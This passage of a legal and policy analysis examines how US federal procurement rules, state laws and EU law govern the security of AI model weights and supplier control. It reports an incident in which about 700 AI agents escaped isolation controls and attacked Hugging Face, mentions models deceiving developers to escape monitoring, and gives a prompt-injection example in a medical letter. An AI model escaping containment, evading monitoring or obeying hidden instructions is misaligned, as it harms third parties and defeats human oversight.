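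Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policies in section 2. A single refusal should not be enough to end a contract. Section 2 also forbids building ideological bias into AI, so the policies cover more than control of the system. The penalty also applies to subcontractors, so a model developer cannot avoid it by selling through a larger defence firm.

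Agencies may end a contract for default or for convenience. After a default, the supplier may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. If the government ends the contract for convenience, it normally pays for the work done so far. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year when national security requires it, for example to keep a critical system running or to test a model. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

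Nguyen and Horowitz see these terms as a way to gain influence over companies whose models the government cannot match. The government offers these companies valuable contracts and help with security, and writes the penalties into the contracts. It has less influence when it needs a particular model more than the company needs the sale, which may be why the memorandum allows waivers.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

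The vendor terms followed a public argument over who controls a supplied model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that President Trump and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk when talks failed in February 2026. The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

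The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A commander who plans around a model also needs to know that it will work as expected. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), Anthropic held that no sale could justify helping with the most harmful uses. The company also argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers.

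The department had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

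That reasoning matters for other suppliers because a company can control a model through its design as well as through a contract or a server. Training shapes which requests a model refuses, and those refusals are built into its weights. Once the model runs on a government computer, the supplier can no longer shut it off, but the trained refusals remain. To change them, an agency needs the right to retrain the model and people who know how.

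Section 2(c) deals with suppliers that secretly change a product after signing, not with those that state their limits beforehand. It does not oblige a company to sell a model without limits, though an agency can refuse to buy one that has them.

The ruling upholding the designation lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude, although the judges delayed the ruling's effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review. No later ruling is known as of early December.

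### If someone copies the weights from a subcontractor

Suppose an AI company adapts its general-purpose model for the Army by training it on controlled repair records. The contract contains the standard defence clause and marks the new weights as controlled. The company hires a small firm to test the model, and the firm keeps the weights in rented cloud storage. One weekend, an intruder uses an employee's stolen access key to copy the weights.

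Before the theft, the AI company had to put the clause in the subcontract, and it was not allowed to share the weights until the subcontractor had reached the required CMMC level. But contractors have no automated tool for checking a subcontractor's status in the government's database, according to the law firm Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*. With outside assessments suspended, the company may have had little to rely on beyond the subcontractor's own claim about its status.

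The testing firm is mainly responsible for detecting the theft. SP 800-171 requires it to review its logs and monitor outgoing traffic, but sets no limit on how much data may leave. The cloud provider guards its buildings and machines, but the intruder looks to its systems like an employee with a valid key. The AI company has no general duty to monitor its subcontractor's cloud, though it can require access to the logs as a condition of the subcontract.

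The firm must report the theft directly to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. It must also give the AI company the report's reference number as soon as practicable. The AI company can't tell from that number what the intruder took, so the subcontract should require a fuller account. The AI company would be wise to file its own report, because the cloud might count as a system that the firm operates on the AI company's behalf.

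The clause does not determine who pays. The Army can end the contract or claim damages from the AI company, which is responsible for its subcontractor's work. The AI company can then try to recover its losses from the subcontractor, but a small firm is unlikely to have enough money or insurance to cover the value of a frontier model. If either company knowingly lied about its security, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. That money would not compensate the AI company for its stolen weights, and the company would probably bear most of the commercial loss itself.

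If the firm had held only the original, general-purpose weights, the defence clause would probably not have applied, and no one would have had to tell the Pentagon that someone had stolen the model underlying the Army's system. Section 1513 could close this gap because it covers weights as components of an acquired system and requires the framework to address incident reporting.

The AI company might also want to replace the Army's version quickly, since a thief with the weights can use them to find inputs that make the model fail. But the company would need the government's approval under NSPM-11's terms before changing or withdrawing the model.

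## What must suppliers of AI to civilian agencies do?

A company that sells a chatbot to a civilian agency usually needs a security authorisation for the cloud service that runs it. If it sells through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, it must also accept a clause, in force since October 2026, on handling the agency's data. These rules give the agency's information substantial protection, but they mostly let the supplier decide how to guard its own model weights.

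### FedRAMP

The authorisation comes from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which saves cloud companies from proving their security separately to every agency. The government started it in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Applying is voluntary, but agencies generally have to use FedRAMP for cloud services that hold federal information, so a company without an authorisation has trouble selling to them.

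Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to summarise disability benefit claims. The supplier first specifies which servers and software run the service. An independent assessor then tests them against a low, moderate or high set of controls from the NIST catalogue that agencies use for their own systems. Other agencies can reuse the results, and the supplier has to keep reporting on its security. In 2025 GSA opened a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks.

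By law, agencies must presume that this assessment is adequate, so the benefits agency need not repeat the tests. But it must still sign its own authority to operate, as it would under the information security act for a system on its own premises. It has to check that disability claims are no more sensitive than the level the assessor tested. It also has to check that the chatbot is inside the boundary, because a supplier may add an AI feature to an authorised product before anyone has assessed the feature. And it has to manage its own accounts, permissions and logs, because an assessor cannot stop it from giving every employee access to every claim.

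FedRAMP also certifies little about the model's behaviour. Even if the server is fully secure, a claimant could hide instructions in a medical letter that make the chatbot reveal someone else's file. The agency has to test for that itself, and for signs that someone tampered with the model before it reached the cloud.

### From memorandum M-25-22 to a contract clause

In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, which addresses what suppliers may do with the data they receive, a question FedRAMP does not settle. The memorandum requires agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, including ones on data ownership and on avoiding dependence on one supplier. Agencies must also prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. M-25-22 binds agencies but not companies, and it does not apply to national security systems.

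A standard clause saves each agency from drafting those terms itself. GSA proposed clause 552.239-7001 under the memorandum, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA released the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause within weeks to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that suppliers had only two weeks to comment and that GSA was not using the formal process for making regulations. GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that Schedule update.

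A heavily revised proposal followed on 17 June. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by 3 August and left open whether a temporary measure or a formal regulation would come next. It chose the temporary measure, announcing the final clause on 28 September and putting it into effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

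The clause is a class deviation, meaning that GSA's contracting staff follow it in place of the published regulation. It binds a company once it is in that company's contract. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials may also add the clause to existing contracts, and that it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. GSA (2026) has promised a full notice and comment period for the regulations that replace its deviations. No dates are known for this clause's formal rulemaking, which *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described as yet to come on 27 November. The clause's wording could therefore change again.

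### When the clause applies

The final clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, AI agents and similar products, including office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the government submits data to the model or receives data from it. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause is automatically removed from a contract when the supplier uses a language model only on its internal systems. It therefore does not cover a consultancy that uses a chatbot only to draft its own staff rota, unless the contracting officer, who manages the contract, decides otherwise. It also does not cover a supplier of software that only forecasts equipment failures, because the clause is about language models.

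Government data means what the agency puts into the model and what comes out. For the benefits agency, that includes the claims, the staff's questions and the summaries. Government data excludes the supplier's own reference material and technical information the system generates about itself.

Usage records fall between the two. If forty investigators at the benefits agency start asking about the same chain of clinics, their individual questions may not be sensitive, but together they show that an inquiry has begun. The March draft mentioned "government usage context" without defining it. The final clause defines it as records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. The definition closely follows a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington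 University, proposed in July.

### Separating and deleting the data

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the most detailed early version of the handling rules. Under the draft, suppliers had to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, which software can do on shared machines. They could let people read the data only when strictly necessary, and had to log this access where the government could see it. When the contract ended, they had to delete the data and all copies, backups and derivatives, and certify in writing that they had done so.

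Will lists the main changes in the final clause and does not mention that any of these duties were removed, which suggests that they survived in some form. The final clause clearly loosens one restriction by allowing cloud hosts and firms that provide support, security or maintenance to access government data, though "only to the extent necessary" for the contract. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so a supplier should check the exact wording in the contract it signs.

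A supplier can easily delete its files of the benefits agency's claims, but if it has already trained its public model on them, no reliable method can remove them from the model's weights. The ban on training without consent therefore matters more than the certificate of deletion, because only the ban can keep the claims out of the model.

### The 72-hour notice

A supplier must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The defence department has a similar deadline, but it is triggered by break-ins. If an engineer copies claims into a training run, the supplier must report a violation even though nobody broke in. If a skilled intruder steals the claims despite good safeguards, the supplier might argue that it did not violate the clause.

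The March draft was stricter on this point. It required suppliers to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours and to give daily updates until they had resolved it. FedRAMP's incident procedures took precedence where they conflicted with the draft. An agency should make sure that FedRAMP's procedures or another term in the contract cover theft, rather than rely on the violation notice to learn of one.

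Suppliers also have seven days to disclose a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers materially worse. The government can suspend use at any time and can run its own automated tests. Those tests could help an agency notice that a model has become easier to misuse, if the agency has staff who know what to test.

### Flow-down and open models

Few chatbots come from a single company. The benefits agency might buy from a reseller that rents servers from a cloud company and licenses a model from a developer. The June proposal applied the duties to all of them. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this included companies with no direct part in the government contract.

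The final clause narrows this to subcontractors that handle government data and that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them and keep evidence that it did, such as signed statements from the subcontractors. A developer that hands its model to the cloud company and never receives a claim appears to have no duties under the clause.

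Open models needed their own terms, because a developer that posts a model online for anyone to download has no contract in which to accept a flow-down. Wiley sets out three definitions:

- A **fully open model** has its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for public inspection.
- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An **open-LLM component** is free, open-source software that forms part of a language model system.

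Contractors do not have to pass down the clause's terms on foreign origin, ownership and control for fully open models or open-LLM components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense as a defence against sabotage, because outsiders can search published training data for planted examples but can learn very little from weights alone about how a model was made. But many of the best freely available models, including the leading Chinese ones, are open-weight, so the exception leaves out the models that agencies are most likely to want.

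It is also unclear what the lack of an exception means in practice. A developer that only publishes weights does not handle government data, so it should not count as a subcontractor. The contractor may have to investigate the model's origins itself. The formal rulemaking would be a good time to settle this.

### What industry objected to and what GSA changed

The drafts changed a great deal in six months, mostly in the suppliers' favour.

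| Issue | March draft | June proposal | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general, with disclosure of all AI used on the contract | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Complete ban, including components | Risk-based checks on foreign ownership | Foreign-control terms remain, with the exceptions for open models |
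| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every service provider | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties depend on handling government data |
| Supplier's existing property | Supplier keeps its base models | Added protection for existing data and trade secrets | Broader definition of existing data |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
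| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The scope drew objections in every round. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, wanted GSA to exempt AI that is merely built into ordinary commercial tools. In August, it complained that "processed by" a language model was still an ambiguous test. GSA responded with the "material feature" test and the exemption for internal use, but it expressly included document and productivity tools in the scope.

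The ban on foreign components went further than M-25-22, which favours American AI without forbidding foreign AI. It would also have been very hard to obey, since programmers worldwide contribute to the open-source software inside most AI products. GSA had dropped the outright ban by June.

The companies disagreed about flow-down. BSA, which represents large software firms, wanted the clause to apply to model developers and to spare most companies that only provide a service built on a model. Nvidia, which publishes open models, wanted the reverse. Its external affairs chief wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, called the flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable. GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle, which is the right one for a clause about data because a company that never receives the agency's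 information cannot leak it.

Much of the argument was unrelated to security. The early drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles" derived from a 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The final clause instead calls for reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, although GSA can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a Center for Democracy & Technology analyst called the final clause a significant improvement, while an industry alliance said that several terms could still keep technology companies out of the market. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

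### Who protects the weights?

Four possible incidents at the benefits agency's supplier show where the protection stops.

GSA wrote the clause for two cases. In one, the supplier trains its public model on the agency's claims without consent, which breaks the terms that M-25-22 tells agencies to impose. In the other, an outsider steals the claims or the staff's questions, both of which are government data, and the theft raises doubts about the supplier's safeguards.

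A thief might instead copy the general-purpose weights from the supplier's research servers. Those weights belong to the supplier and contain no government data, so the clause gives the agency no clear right even to hear about the theft. Like the defence department's cloud levels, FedRAMP protects only the copy on the authorised servers.

Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) argued that the June proposal still controlled the AI system as well as the data. The terms on testing, change notices and suspension do control the system, and they remain in the final clause. But they concern how the model behaves for the government and don't address how the supplier guards its weights.

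The hardest case is a model that the supplier trains further on claims, with the agency's permission. The March draft gave the government ownership of such custom models and required the supplier to keep them confidential and delete them at the end. After contractors objected to the ownership terms, the June proposal let them keep more of the intellectual property. The weights of such a model do not fit easily into a definition based on inputs and outputs. The agency should therefore name them in its order, as a defence buyer should, and state who owns them, where the supplier may keep them and when it must delete them.

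## How do the obligations on American private developers compare?

A US company that trains a frontier model without a government contract has no federal duty to meet a particular security standard for its weights. California requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, and New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. Both states let the developer decide how strong that protection should be, whereas a federal agency has to start from NIST's controls.

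Some general laws still apply, but none of them sets a standard for guarding weights. Export controls restrict who may receive the weights. Trade secret law lets the company sue a thief, but only if it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Under a 2023 securities rule, a listed company must tell investors about any cybersecurity incident it judges material.

### California's SB 53

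California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has been binding since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

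A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by staff or outsiders. The duty therefore applies to the model itself and covers sabotage as well as theft, but it does not mention algorithmic insights.

The act sets no minimum level of security, so a company could describe weak security and comply by providing it. A company may also redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it has to explain the redaction in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

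The act does not define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the word covers weights that stay on a company's servers while millions of people use the model over the internet. The sensible reading is that it does, since the weights are worth as much to a thief after the launch as before it. But a company could argue that it released the model when it began selling access.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. However, stealing or tampering with model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied an unreleased model from a Californian company's research servers, neither rule would require the company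 to report the theft at that point, and the state might not hear of it until someone had used the model to hurt people.

Lawmakers weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

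No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI broke the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but thought its broad duties were not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments that followed, which bring the act closer to California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026).

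New York's thresholds and its narrow treatment of stolen weights are identical to California's. The table compares the rest of SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Binding | Enacted; binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Security of unreleased weights | Describe the company's approach | Describe "in detail" how the company handles it |
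| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, naming major owners |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add requirements | The legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

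New York's office could make the bigger difference over time because it may consider new reporting duties without waiting for the legislature. It could, for example, ask developers to report stolen weights before anyone gets hurt. Privately held developers must also name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, which resembles part of the check for a facility clearance. But the act doesn't let New York make a foreign investor give up influence.

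Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The Trump administration opposes this kind of state law. In January 2026 the attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) announced a Department of Justice group to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* expects the group to argue that laws such as SB 53 violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Manatt considers such theories fragile or untested, and notes that an executive order cannot override state law by itself. In April the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* warns that other states could be next. No court is known to have blocked SB 53.

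A bipartisan draft bill in the House would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In California, by contrast, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

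### Do the state laws reach public projects?

Both laws apply to a "person" who trains a frontier model. New York's definition includes companies, joint ventures and "any other nongovernmental organization", so it excludes government agencies. California's act does not define the word, but American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government unless the legislature indicates otherwise. Neither state counts the federal government's lawful activity as a catastrophic risk. California lawmakers amended SB 53 to add that exemption, according to a legislative analysis.

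Laboratory contractors are mostly private organisations, so the wording can cover them. One company runs Lawrence Livermore in California and another runs Brookhaven on Long Island. Either would become a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, but the 10<sup>26</sup> operations required would take the Venado supercomputer roughly three years at about 40% of its top speed. A laboratory is more likely to further train an existing frontier model. That probably would not make it a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the laboratory itself used or planned to use. This is arguable, because both acts count the original training run towards the model's total.

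For a contractor that did cross the threshold, neither act settles whether the public money that pays for a laboratory counts as the contractor's revenue. Without that money, many contractors might fall below $500 million.

New York's act mentions joint ventures, so a company cannot avoid it by training its model through a jointly owned firm. It is less clear how the act would treat a venture that includes a federal agency, but this would seldom matter because most joint research with laboratories creates no new organisation. A company that trains a model has the usual duties whether or not a laboratory helped.

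New York specifically exempts Empire AI, a public-private consortium of universities and research institutes that shares computers partly paid for by the state. Universities in the state are also exempt when they do academic research. California has no such exemption. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state funds the work. The plan must cover costs, governance and staffing, but it doesn't have to cover security.

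California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a company to disclose how it protects a model, that term would override SB 53's duty to publish. New York's act has no equivalent clause, so a company there would have to rely on redactions or on the Constitution.

### Intergovernmental immunity

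The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The Supreme Court has based a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity on this principle since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), when it stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. Under the doctrine, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or treat the government, or companies that work for it, worse than others. Congress can waive the immunity but must do so clearly.

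*Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) arose at the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, on the site where SB Energy is now leasing land. Ohio had ordered the private company running the plant to pay extra compensation to a worker hurt through a safety violation. The Supreme Court held that a federally owned facility doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation even when a contractor runs it. The worker still won, because Congress had clearly allowed state compensation laws to apply on federal property.

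In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation. The law covered only people who worked there for the federal government's contractors, so it discriminated against the government.

However, contractors do not get all of the government's protection. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Court allowed the state to tax companies that worked for the Energy Department at Los Alamos and Sandia, although the government ultimately bore the cost.

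SB 53 doesn't discriminate against federal work. But if Lawrence Livermore trained a frontier model on federally owned computers for the nuclear weapons programme, a California penalty for failing to publish a security framework would look like direct state regulation of that work. No known federal statute permits such regulation, and the Energy Department would probably win a challenge to the penalty.

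OpenAI gets no such protection merely because a copy of o3 is on Venado. A state can still regulate what the company does with its other copies. Nor is a commercial model protected if OpenAI trains it at Portsmouth for its own customers, because the training is not federal work even though the land is federal. New York's act would cover the model once it operated in New York.

### Executive Order 14409

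The federal government relies mainly on cooperation with private developers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and it binds the officials it names but leaves companies free to decline. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
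2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to help organisations such as power companies and hospitals strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore come before the early release to partners, not just before the public launch.

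Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorise a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to Section 3 of the order, so powers under other laws remain. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

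When the government gets access to an unreleased model, the order requires "appropriate" protection for its confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. It sets no standard for any of these. It also leaves open whether access means a copy of the weights or a login to the company's servers, which would leave the weights where they are. A copy would give spies a second target when the model may be the most capable in the world.

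Other laws fill part of the gap. The federal information security act covers any copy of the model on an agency's computers, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot sue under it. Before handing anything over, the company should sign an agreement stating where the government will keep the model, who may use it, when the government must delete it and who pays if it leaks.

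The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that a voluntary process has gaps if major developers stay out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges who meets it, and that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, check the assessments, because their staff already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. These checks would make the decisions more credible, but more people would handle a model before its release.

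### What the laboratories promise

Leading developers published security policies before any state required them, and these differ in how specific they are.

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included more than 100 security controls and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic designed them to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, and said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or states determined to target the company. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities, and also during the development of a model with "Critical" capabilities.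 Several companies have also signed the European Union's code of practice.

Google DeepMind's security levels are the easiest for an outsider to check because RAND has published what each one involves, but they were recommendations rather than firm promises.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties against a large developer that fails to keep the promises in its published framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The attorney general cannot stop the company from weakening the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers about their security.

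The first major test came from a developer's own models rather than from spies. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The attack lasted two and a half days and reached five customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

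The caption of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 fits the facts poorly. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The unfair competition law allows penalties of only up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but it also lets a court order a company to change its practices. SB 53's duties on frameworks and incidents are backed only by fines.

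Private groups have fewer options. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act creates no right for individuals to sue. Four advocacy groups are instead suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law over a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under that law have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for groups that object to a general danger.

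### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the federal government more power over frontier developers. None is law as of early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

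| Proposal | Main difference | Would it cover government-built models? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Probably not an agency's; possibly a contractor's |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval needed before the release of an advanced model | Probably not if the model stays inside government |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others | Probably not an agency's; possibly a contractor's |

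The answers in the last column are inferences, because it is unconfirmed whether any proposal defines "developer" to include federal agencies. The Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, and applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Congress would therefore have to name agencies to cover them. A law could more easily cover a laboratory contractor, which is a separate organisation. Unlike a state, Congress doesn't face intergovernmental immunity when it regulates federal laboratories.

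A duty that starts at release would still miss much of what government builds. An agency might train a model for its own analysts, run it for years on a classified network and never release it. Congress could instead have the duty start when training ends or when staff first use the model.

### An agency and a private developer compared

An agency has more security rules to follow than a private developer but almost no duty to explain its security to the public. A large private developer must explain its security publicly and can be fined for not doing what it said, but it sets its own standard. A developer with a strong framework could therefore protect a model better than an agency that chose a low impact rating. However, the agency's authorising official must look at the results of a security assessment before the system goes live, while neither state requires anyone outside the company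 to check a private developer's security.

The table assumes an agency that builds its own model and a private developer large enough for both state laws.

| | Federal agency | Private developer with no government contract |
|---|---|---|
| Required standard | NIST controls based on the impact rating; stricter rules for national security systems | No set standard; the company must follow its own published framework |
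| Outside checking | Assessors who did not build the system; a yearly evaluation, usually by the inspector general | None required; the framework must describe any use of outside experts to assess catastrophic risks |
| Incident reporting | The federal incident centre, or defence officials for national security systems; Congress within 7 days if the incident is major | California within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours from 2027; stolen weights count only if someone dies or is injured |
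| Public disclosure | No general duty to publish how it protects a model | A framework and a report on each new model, with redactions allowed |
| Staff vetting | Background checks; clearances for classified work | None required by either state law |
| Penalties | No fines on the agency; discipline for staff, and prison for some leaks of classified information | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million and then $3 million in New York from 2027 |

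## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat publicly built AI?

The European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. A ministry that supplies a model as capable as the leading commercial ones has the same binding duty as OpenAI to protect its weights, although the Act largely exempts national security and scientific research. The United Kingdom has no comparable law. British departments must follow the government's own security standards, which go further than the law requires of private AI developers but were not written specifically for model weights.

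### When a public body counts as a provider

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the "provider". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's first chapter as amended in July 2026, shows that a provider can be a company, a person or a "public authority, agency or other body". A public body becomes the provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that launches a chatbot under its own name is therefore the provider, even if a contractor built it. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, readers have to infer how the law treats public bodies.

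The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the part of it that engineers train. The duties on general-purpose models start only when someone places the model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. A ministry that trains a model for its own use might argue that these duties don't apply because its activity isn't commercial.

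*Recital 97* of the Act weakens that argument. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system that the provider puts into service. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not of the most capable models. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, so a ministry could still contest the point in court.

Joint projects need to settle who the provider is. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is usually the consortium or its coordinator, depending on the contracts. A body that trains an existing model further normally becomes the new model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most agencies that adapt a commercial model will stay far below that threshold.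 The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What the Act leaves out

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government body or a company runs them. It still covers AI used for policing and public security.

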